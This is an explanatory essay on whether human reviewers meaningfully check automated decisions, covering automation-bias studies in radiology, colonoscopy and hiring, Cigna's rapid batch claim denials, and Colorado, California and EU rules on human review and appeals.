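The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the estimates improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

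To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues use a model of how a radiologist updates a belief:

log(final odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(own odds)

Here L is how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A perfect reasoner would set both b and d to 1. They would also calculate L only among patients whose X-rays look the same to them as this one, because their own odds already include part of what the AI has detected.

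The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, so b was lower than d. They also treated the estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1. The AI's estimate, taken alone, would triple the odds. But that estimate is based mostly on the same shadow, so it should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.2, to 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 71%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence gets odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. If they also give the estimate only half its proper weight (b = 0.5), they get about 3.5 to 1, or 78%, which is still too high despite the discount.

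In the model, a radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still makes better decisions with it than without it, but double counting can make the AI harmful.

Reading the case first does not prevent double counting. In one version of the experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then the same cases with it, the sequence that Colorado's Standard 1 would have rewarded. Across the whole experiment, the researchers found no evidence that the order of the conditions affected the quality of the diagnoses. This is weaker evidence about anchoring than the dog X-ray study, because it mostly compares whole blocks of cases. But it gives no reason to think that people combine two opinions well just because they formed their own first.

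A formula can combine the AI's estimate with the radiologist's, instead of leaving the radiologist to do it. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a patient who has the condition above one who doesn't. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its estimate with the radiologist's unaided one scored 0.88. The independent human judgment therefore improved accuracy, but radiologists did not achieve this gain when they combined the estimates themselves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its estimate, and few to a radiologist who has.

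Breast screening already has a procedure, double reading, that can keep human and AI opinions separate. Two radiologists assess each mammogram, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes replacing one of them with AI as an alternative to showing AI results to a radiologist during the reading. The remaining radiologist then doesn't have to resist an answer already on the screen. However, someone must still settle disagreements, and that person will probably see both opinions and face the same problem when weighing them.

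### Interfaces that ask for an answer first

Software can require users to answer first by hiding its output until they do. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

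Taken together, the three obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than those who saw the advice immediately. People who faced the obstacles still accepted some wrong suggestions on questions they would have answered better alone. The main result pools the three obstacles, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having people answer first.

People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on the AI. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from these designs. A lender that adds such a step could find that it helps its most careful officers most and those who click through the queue least.

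Other experiments have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that an earlier study by Green and Chen found only marginal gains in accuracy from making people record a prediction first, and that one of their own found no difference. The veterinary radiologists also disliked the extra step. On a seven-point scale, those who read the images first rated the AI 2.5 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group. But they took no longer per image, so the extra step may sometimes only seem to slow people down, whereas the 30-second wait always does.

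People with less experience may be more willing to change a first answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents rated mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. They gave a fairly even mix of reasons for changing a rating: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An overlooked finding is a good reason to change an answer, but changing it out of trust alone is still automation bias, even after an independent first answer. Recording reviewers' reasons could help an auditor tell the two apart.

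Doctors now also get advice from language models, which state their conclusions in confident prose. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested the idea directly. In one 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents received risk estimates for breast images, some of them deliberately wrong, each with a written interpretation. The researchers counted it as automation bias whenever a resident's rating or treatment plan matched a wrong suggestion. But the resident might have made the same mistake unaided. Recording the resident's answer before showing the estimate would show whether that was so.

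### What the legal condition leaves out

Staney quotes the grounds for rebuttal in Colorado's adopted rules, and a judgment recorded before the reviewer saw the score is not among them. Such a record could still help a company prove that its review was independent, and it could well count as the "other contemporaneous evidence" that Crenshaw found in the October draft. But companies don't have to keep one.

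The remaining condition is therefore access to other information, but the mammogram experiment shows how little this can guarantee. The radiologists would probably have passed a test like California's, yet the inexperienced ones failed to correct four out of five wrong suggestions. Colorado's 2026 Act addresses the problem more directly through a separate right to human review after an adverse decision. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The Act forbids deference, but reviewers may not realize that a score has anchored their judgment.

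The studies support the legal condition in one respect, because information that the software lacks seems to be worth more than a second look at what it has already used. On average, clinical history, which CheXpert never received, made the radiologists' estimates about 4% more accurate, while the AI's estimates did not improve them. Similarly, the suppliers' extra discretion in the slider experiment reduced credit risk only for customers about whom little was public. But the laws count both new information and information the software has already used as "other information", so rereading the scored application counts the same as phoning the applicant.

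Rereading the file still matters when the software has misread it, as it did with the repaid debt. Seeing the score early could do the most harm in these cases, because the officer is checking the same pages the software read and nothing in the score suggests a mistake.

A lender could check whether this is happening by testing a random sample of applications rather than every case. For each sampled application, it would hide the score until the officer had entered a decision, then record any change and the reason for it. The first decisions would be direct evidence of what the officer would have decided without the software, and comparing them with the final decisions would show how much the score changes the officer's decisions.

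## Knowledge, time and workload

An officer who reads the application before seeing the score can still miss the repaid debt. They may not know how a settled debt appears in the file, or they may have 200 files to finish that day and not read far enough to find it. Most of the laws compared earlier call for a competent reviewer, and under Colorado's 2026 rules it also matters whether the reviewer had enough time.

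Competence covers several kinds of knowledge. A loan officer may understand lending but not know where the software tends to go wrong. Another may have been an excellent judge of applications five years ago but lost some of that skill by doing little since except agreeing with the software. Some of the laws require knowledge of the subject and others require knowledge of the system, but none requires a company to check whether its reviewers could still do the job unaided.

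### Clinicians shown a biased model

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested whether medical knowledge protects people from a faulty system, and whether showing them what the system based its output on helps. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

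Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had relied on.

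Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, gives the changes from that baseline in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The clinicians made about 15% fewer correct diagnoses with the biased model than with no AI, even though they had the training, the X-ray and the final say. The explanations recovered about two percentage points of the lost accuracy, which could be due to chance.

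That second result is more surprising because the explanations revealed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A doctor who saw that a pneumonia model was relying on bone density had a good reason to ignore it. Explanations seem to add little even when the AI is helpful. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and highlighted images. The gain from adding highlighted images was not statistically significant.

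A highlighted image only shows where the model looked in one case, though, and the clinician still has to work out that this points to a fault in the system. A plain statement that the model diagnoses pneumonia too often in very old patients would be much easier to use, as would telling a loan officer that the software misjudges self-employed people. Jabbour and colleagues did not test statements like that. Their survey also used written cases, so clinicians could not go back to the patient and ask another question.

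### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

General training about AI is easier to provide and document than a list of one system's faults. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their answers critically.

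The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes each. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, along with their usual reference works. Half of the doctors received them unmodified. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Blinded assessors scored the doctors' reasoning at 84.9% in the group with unmodified advice and 73.3% in the group whose advice contained errors, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% in the other group. These figures are averages over all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors on the three cases with wrong advice. If the six cases were equally hard and the correct advice worked equally well in both groups, the doctors with flawed advice got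 about 62% of those three right.

That catch rate is much higher than most of the radiologists achieved in the mammogram experiment, but the task was different and using the AI was optional. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of the doctors counted as catching the wrong answer may never have seen it.

The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped, because all 44 doctors had taken it. The comparison group received good advice instead of none, so part of the 14-point gap may come from the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors. The trial does show that doctors with a training certificate and 12 minutes per case can still miss many planted errors.

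Subject knowledge still seems to help. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which doctors tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, whereas laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. The doctors resisted the AI less when they saw its suggestion first.

### Skill that fades without practice

A reviewer who relies on software for years may lose the skill needed to check it. Colonoscopy is a good field for studying this because doctors have a standard measure of skill, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

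In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

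Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 points. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had it. On these figures, the software made up for only about half of the decline, which it may have caused.

The decline in detection may have had another cause. Nobody randomized the timing, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age, sex and other recorded differences, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The clinics with the best initial rates fell furthest,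 a pattern that chance alone would tend to produce. Advanced adenomas are arguably the ones that matter most, and the number found per examination did not change.

Even if the software did cause the decline, three months is a short time for someone with 28 years' experience to lose a skill. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without the software. That would be a loss of effort, which can presumably come back faster than skill.

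The study drew several published letters. In one with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that it is reasonable for doctors to practice a task less once a tool does it reliably. They considered this unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for proper trials.

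Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) tracked detection for three years at one Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had the software. Unaided detection improved among doctors who were already good at it and stayed about the same among the others. A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

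*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors without the software found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter attributes this to the software drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. That is only one reading of an observational study, but it shows how reviewers can miss more of the serious cases even when their overall detection rate does not fall.

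*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that, in a much larger US study, detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at veterans' clinics that received a similar device and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. The rise measures performance where doctors had the device available, so the study can't settle the question of skill. An accompanying editorial raised the concern that trainees who learn with such a device might have gaps in their skill that nobody notices until the device is gone.

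A diploma and ten years in the job are evidence of what a loan officer could once do. But if the officer has spent the last three of those years looking at applications with a score attached, the lender has no evidence of how well they now judge an application without the score.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Time is the easiest condition for companies to neglect, because automation is meant to save reviewers' time. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had a system called PXDX that checked whether the tests and procedures in each claim were on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If they weren't, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed the denial.

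In 2023, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records of how long this took. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

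One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Five minutes per file would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. Even an expert could not have reviewed each case individually in 1.2 seconds.

One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland man whose doctor had suspected it. Cigna said the test was not medically necessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The company had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

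Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PXDX, told ProPublica that the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that having doctors review each one would be an "administrative hassle". The Hospitalist reported that two members later sued Cigna in California over the system.

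The records don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If Muney is right about the list, most may have been correct under the members' plans. But at that speed the doctors could have caught almost none of the errors, because the facts that would have exposed them were in files the doctors did not open.

### Laws that leave denials to clinicians

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues can make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Colorado's House Bill 26-1139, from 2026, likewise requires a clinician to decide coverage denials.

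Requiring a doctor's decision would not have been enough to stop PXDX. Many states already required insurers' doctors to review medical denials, and Cigna's doctors signed its denials. The California law's list of what the clinician must consider is more useful, because a doctor who never opens the file hasn't considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time or maximum caseload. An insurer could have its doctors open every file for 20 seconds, and a regulator would have to argue about whether that was long enough to consider everything on the list.

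### Better software, less effort

Reviewers who have enough time may still not use it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people sensibly put in less effort as the software improves, and that this can make decisions worse overall.

In a simplified version of the argument, let e be the chance that the output is wrong and C the effort of checking it, in units where a correct decision is worth 1. An officer who accepts the output without checking can expect 1 − e. If checking always reveals the right answer, an officer who checks gets 1 − C. Officers will therefore check only if e > C.

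Let C be 0.1. If the software is wrong 25% of the time, the officer checks every case and gets them all right. If the lender upgrades to software that is wrong 8% of the time, the officer stops checking, and 8% of decisions are wrong. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the software's predictions are more certain for some cases than others, and the reviewer checks only the doubtful ones, which become fewer as the software becomes more precise. The assumption that checking always works makes the result starker than it would be with real officers.

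To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 résumés each for a job that required mathematics. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters judged four résumés alone and eight with AI advice, receiving feedback on each, and then 32 more that counted toward a bonus. He randomly assigned them no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told them how accurate it was.

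| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Decisions that followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI. Everyone had been hired for an hour, which allows about 80 seconds per résumé, so the recruiters with the 85% AI could have taken longer but chose not to.

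The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance. The group with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Much of the weaker AI's benefit came from recruiters with more experience. With the perfect AI, these recruiters did worse than their less experienced colleagues because they overrode it more.

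Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate would have done far better by always following it. He reads the experiment as a case for taking people out of simple prediction tasks, not for keeping them alert. The figures in the table support him, because they imply that these recruiters corrected about half of the AI's mistakes but wrongly changed about a fifth of its correct recommendations, reducing the number of right answers per 1,000 from 850 to 744. However, the same calculation for the 75% accurate AI implies that recruiters corrected about 95% of its mistakes. That is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the rates of following the AI may not be a reliable guide.

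Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but he is more confident in the results on time and effort. The two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One said it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other said it had performed "well" and made "some". Either difference could have changed how hard people worked.

### Why people miss rare errors

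Even a reviewer who is trying hard will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as in the laboratory search task described earlier. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found the same effect in mammography. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' ordinary work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

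The images were the same, so the difference came from what the readers expected. Research on visual search suggests that expectation affects people in two ways. Someone who almost never finds a target gives up sooner on each image and may stop before looking at the right spot. They also want stronger evidence before reporting a target, because nearly every suspicious shadow they have seen turned out to be nothing.

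Wanting stronger evidence is partly rational, as signal detection theory shows. Take an officer with considerable skill, who could catch 84% of wrong outputs if they were willing to change 16% of the right ones by mistake. An officer who wants as few errors as possible should override only when the signs of a mistake outweigh the odds against one, which equal the break-even ratio (1 − p)/p. In the standard model, that policy gives the following results:

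| System's error rate | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors per 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 4.5% | 200 | 112 |
| 8% | 41% | 1.3% | 80 | 59 |
| 4% | 28% | 0.5% | 40 | 34 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 10 | about 10 |

The officer is equally skilled in every row. Their catch rate falls from 62% to 10% only because the software has improved, and trying to keep it at 62% would create more errors than it removed. If missing an error does far more harm than a false alarm, as with cancer, the officer should be more willing to override at every error rate. The catch rate still falls as errors become rarer.

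Giving up early is harder to defend, because an officer who stops on page two never weighs the evidence on page three. A drop in effort like the one Dell'Acqua observed would add to the problem, since a reviewer with a very accurate system has less reason to look and less practice at finding anything.

Better software can be worth buying even if officers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a lender's officers miss errors at the rates seen in the laboratory task, 16% when the software is wrong 10% of the time and 30% when it is wrong 1% of the time. They would miss 16 errors per 1,000 decisions with the old software and 3 with the new. But the lender would now be relying on the software and getting little protection from the officers. If an update then made the software start counting every repaid debt, officers who had seen almost nothing wrong for a year would be slow to notice.

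### What an auditor could check from records

Records are most useful for showing that a reviewer could not have done the job. An auditor can time a careful reading of a typical loan application and compare that time with the lender's staffing. If a proper reading takes four minutes, 200 applications take more than 13 hours, so an officer who clears 200 a day is not reading them properly. Cigna's own scorecards contained everything an auditor would have needed for this calculation. A record of four minutes spent on a file doesn't prove that the officer read it, because the file can stay open while the officer does something else.

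| Condition | What records can show | What needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Caseload, staff hours, and how long files stayed open | Whether the reviewer used the time to look for errors |
| Subject knowledge | Qualifications, experience and training | Whether the reviewer recognizes a wrong output, using planted errors |
| Knowledge of the system's faults | Whether the company identified the faults and told reviewers about them | Whether reviewers catch those faults, using planted errors of the same kinds |
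| Skill without the system | Results of earlier unaided work, if the company kept them | Current skill, using cases with known answers and the output hidden |
| Sustained attention | Which pages the reviewer opened, and any sudden drop in time per case | The catch rate for planted errors that are about as rare as real ones |

The last test requires many reviews. If a lender keeps planted errors rare by adding one to every 200 applications, it needs 6,000 applications to place thirty. An officer who handles 25 a day would take about a year to review them. A lender with ten officers could get a figure for the whole team in about five weeks, but it would not know which officers had stopped looking.

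## Review on request, after the decision

In review on request, a human looks at a decision again after it has been made, because the person affected asked. A refused loan applicant may know straight away what the loan officer missed. If the refusal letter mentions an unpaid debt, for example, the applicant may remember repaying it last year and still have the receipt. Review on request lets the applicant show the receipt to someone who can change the result. Lawyers often use "human review" both for this and for a clerk confirming refusals before they go out, but the two have little in common.

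### The right to contest a decision

In the EU, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to request human review of solely automated decisions that a company makes under a contract or with their consent. The article sets no standards for the reviewer. The 2018 guidelines from EU data protection authorities call for a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and who assesses all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

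An applicant has no such right under Article 22(3) if an officer meaningfully considered the application first, even if the officer made the wrong decision. California's rules have a similar gap. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Exceptions include some tools that only assess whether a person can do a job or a course. But if the business meets California's test for human involvement, its software does not count as ADMT, and the business does not have to offer the applicant an opt-out or an appeal.

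Under Colorado's 2026 Act, people can ask for a review even if a human made the decision, as long as the software's output materially influenced it. They can also correct factual errors in their data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can therefore correct a wrong salary, but has to request a review to dispute a score of 580.

The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would give people a fairly strong right to correct their data. If a lender had obtained a debt record from someone else and had no documents to support it, the applicant's word would be enough to establish that the record was wrong. The applicant could then have the lender redo the decision with the corrected data.

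### Colorado's standards for the reviewer

The Act itself requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, who must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The August draft added detail. The reviewer had to:

- be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did, "whenever feasible"
- understand the subject well enough for the type of decision and the harm it could do
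- have training in accurate and objective decision-making, in what information the software considered, and in recognizing when more evidence would help
- be free from steering by upper management and safe from retaliation
- work without help from ADMT

The protection from pressure is meant for reviewers like the German and Italian professionals who had full power to reject a recommendation but put their employer's interests first.

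The Act does not count tools that only summarize information as ADMT, so under the August wording a reviewer could probably have used software to condense a sixty-page file, despite the ban on automated help. The reviewer would then have missed whatever the summary left out.

The draft also did not require the company to hide the score from the reviewer. It required the reviewer to be independent of the colleague who made the decision, but a reviewer who starts with a score of 580 and a refusal can still anchor on both.

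Within 10 days of a request, the company had to confirm receipt and explain how it would handle the review. It had 45 days to finish. Where possible, it had to put the adverse outcome on hold during the review. In its answer, the company had to state the result, the type of review, the factors the reviewer considered and the reasons. The reasons had to address the requester's evidence, not just repeat how the software generally works.

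The company also had to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the evidence and information about the system available to them, the times of the review, and a written justification. Anyone checking the recorded times would have been able to spot reviews as short as Cigna's 1.2-second denials.

### From the August draft to the adopted rules

The Department revised these standards in October and adopted the rules in November. Staney and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes several of the adopted provisions.

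| | August draft | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a request for review | 10 days | 10 days |
| Finish the review | 45 days | 45 days |
| Automated help | ADMT may not assist | AI "may not assist" |
| Answer a request for more information about the system | At once online or by phone, 10 business days by mail or email | 15 days |
| Grounds for declining a review | Seven factors, with the burden of proof on the company | Rules set out when a company can decline |
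| Financial services covered | Credit, deposit accounts, money transfers and similar services | Loan servicing and debt collection expressly included |

The last change gives borrowers a clearer claim to a review if software leads a bank to send their overdue accounts to a debt collector.

Business groups thought the October version was still too strict. Crenshaw told the Department that its review rule remained more prescriptive than the Act, which in the Chamber's view requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. The Department may have changed other details between August and November, so the draft's worked examples are best read as a guide to the Department's thinking.

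### When a company can decline

A Colorado company has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven factors for judging this:

- the type of review
- the size of the harm
- whether the company can reverse the outcome
- how much the primary evidence would add
- the company's size and capacity
- the cost and technical feasibility of the review
- whether qualified reviewers are available

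No single factor was decisive, and a company that wanted to decline a review had to prove its case with specific evidence. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The company could rebut this by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

The last of these grounds is risky because a company that has not looked at the applicant's evidence cannot easily know that the evidence could not matter. This may be obvious in some cases, such as when a grant program has a fixed income limit and the applicant agrees that they earn more. In most other cases, the company would have to do much of the review to show that no review was needed.

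### Two leases and a store card

In the draft's first example, a property management company uses software to decide whose leases to renew. The software analyzes two years of rent payments and rule violations and predicts that one low-income tenant is unlikely to pay. The company relies on the prediction and does not renew the lease. The tenant asks for the data and finds that it omits an investigation's finding that the tenant was not at fault for some of the violations. The tenant requests a review and sends proof.

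The reviewer first has to work out what kind of review could change the result. Checking the software would be pointless because it would still have no information about the investigation, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's proof. Since the tenant stands to lose their home, the draft presumes that considering this proof is commercially reasonable.

In the second example, the tenant's data are all correct and show no violations and two years of full, on-time rent payments. The reviewer knows how the software should behave and suspects a malfunction, so a meaningful review requires auditing the software. If the audit finds a fault, the company can fix it and run the decision again. If the company can't fix it, the reviewer has to judge the tenant's evidence from scratch.

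Rerunning the software seems to conflict with the ban on automated help. Perhaps the Department saw the audit as the review and the rerun as a new decision. Either way, the tenant could ask for a human and end up with a second automated prediction.

In the third example, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout and is refused. On review, a human confirms that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the store's minimum. The reviewer doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence.

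That is a sensible way to treat a small loss, but it would not help a shopper whose credit score is low because a credit bureau lists a repaid debt as unpaid. The software applied the minimum correctly, but the score was wrong. The shopper would have to notice the error and either correct the record or send proof with the request. If the shopper sends proof, the draft suggests that the review would cover it. A shopper who writes only "I think this is wrong" might get the narrower check.

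### Why complaints are a good place to look for errors

Suppose the lender's software refuses 400 of its 1,000 applicants, and 40 of those refusals are wrong. People who know the lender has made a mistake are more likely to complain, so say 30% of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, compared with 5% of the correctly refused ones. The reviewer reverses three-quarters of the wrong refusals they see and, by mistake, a ninth of the correct ones.

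| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 40 | 360 |
| Applicants who ask for a review | 12 | 18 |
| Refusals the reviewer reverses | 9 | 2 |
| Refusals that stand | 31 | 358 |

Only 10% of all the refusals are wrong, but 40% of the contested ones are. The break-even ratio of catches to false overrides therefore falls from 9 to 1.5. At the earlier costs of $2,000 for a wrongful refusal and $6,000 for a loan that defaults, the reviews are worth an average of $200 each before the reviewer's time. If the same person reviewed all 400 refusals with the same skill, the lender and its applicants would lose an average of $450 per review. The reviews on request do better because applicants contested the files in which mistakes are more common.

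People who request a review may also help the reviewer judge the case by supplying facts the software lacked, such as a receipt. Errors would be more common in these cases than among all decisions, so the reviewer has more reason to keep looking for them.

But the reviewer still corrects only 9 of the 40 wrong refusals, because 28 of the people wrongly refused never ask for a review. The catch rate is the share who ask multiplied by the share of those cases the reviewer corrects, or 30% × 75% = 22.5%. The other 40 of the software's 80 errors are loans to people who will not repay. Review on request leaves these uncorrected, because nobody asks a lender to reconsider an approval.

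Better explanations could raise the share of wrongly refused people who ask for a review. The August draft required the company to give specific reasons, such as a credit score of 580 that triggered automatic refusal, and to identify any inference behind the decision. If the refusal letter cites only "internal standards", applicants have about the same reason to complain whether or not they have a good case, and the lender loses most of the benefit of letting applicants choose which cases are reviewed.

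Complaining also takes time, confidence and some skill with forms. If the people who lack these are also the ones the software misjudges most often, review on request will miss errors where they are most common.

### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

US health insurance shows how few people contest a decision. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits mostly to people aged 65 and over, often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that the plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

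Multiplying the two percentages gives 9.6%. Appeals therefore changed the outcome of about 306,000 denials, while 2.9 million stood.

People choose which denials to appeal, so the share overturned on appeal, about 82%, may not hold for all denials. Even if every overturned denial was wrong and every denial the insurers upheld was right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all the uncontested denials were right, to 97.9%, if all of them were wrong.

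An insurer's denial may have been correct even if it was rightly overturned on appeal. For example, the doctor may have left a scan out of the original request and sent it with the appeal.

A random sample gives a better estimate of the error rate. The US health department's inspector general examined a sample of prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below KFF's 82%, though the two figures come from different years and use different standards.

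People contest other insurance decisions even less. KFF found that patients with plans sold through HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered, so appeals reversed fewer than one denial in 200. Many of those claims were for care the patient had already received, which may partly explain the lower appeal rate.

None of these figures separate denials by software from denials by people. They are also a weak guide to lending and hiring, because a rejected job applicant usually has nobody to argue the case, as a patient's doctor often can. Colorado's August draft would have made lenders and employers keep records of each review but not publish the totals. An outsider could have repeated the Medicare calculation for a lender from these records only if the lender or the attorney general released them.

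### Reversals as a sign of good review

The August draft stated that a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful", which could mislead a company about what a good review is.

A reversal proves that the reviewer had the power to change the result and was willing to use it, but not that they read anything. In the example above, a reviewer who reversed all 30 contested refusals without opening a file would correct 12 errors and create 18. The careful reviewer reversed 11, correcting 9 errors and creating 2, and confirmed the other 19. Judged by reversals alone, the reviewer who read nothing would look better than the careful one.

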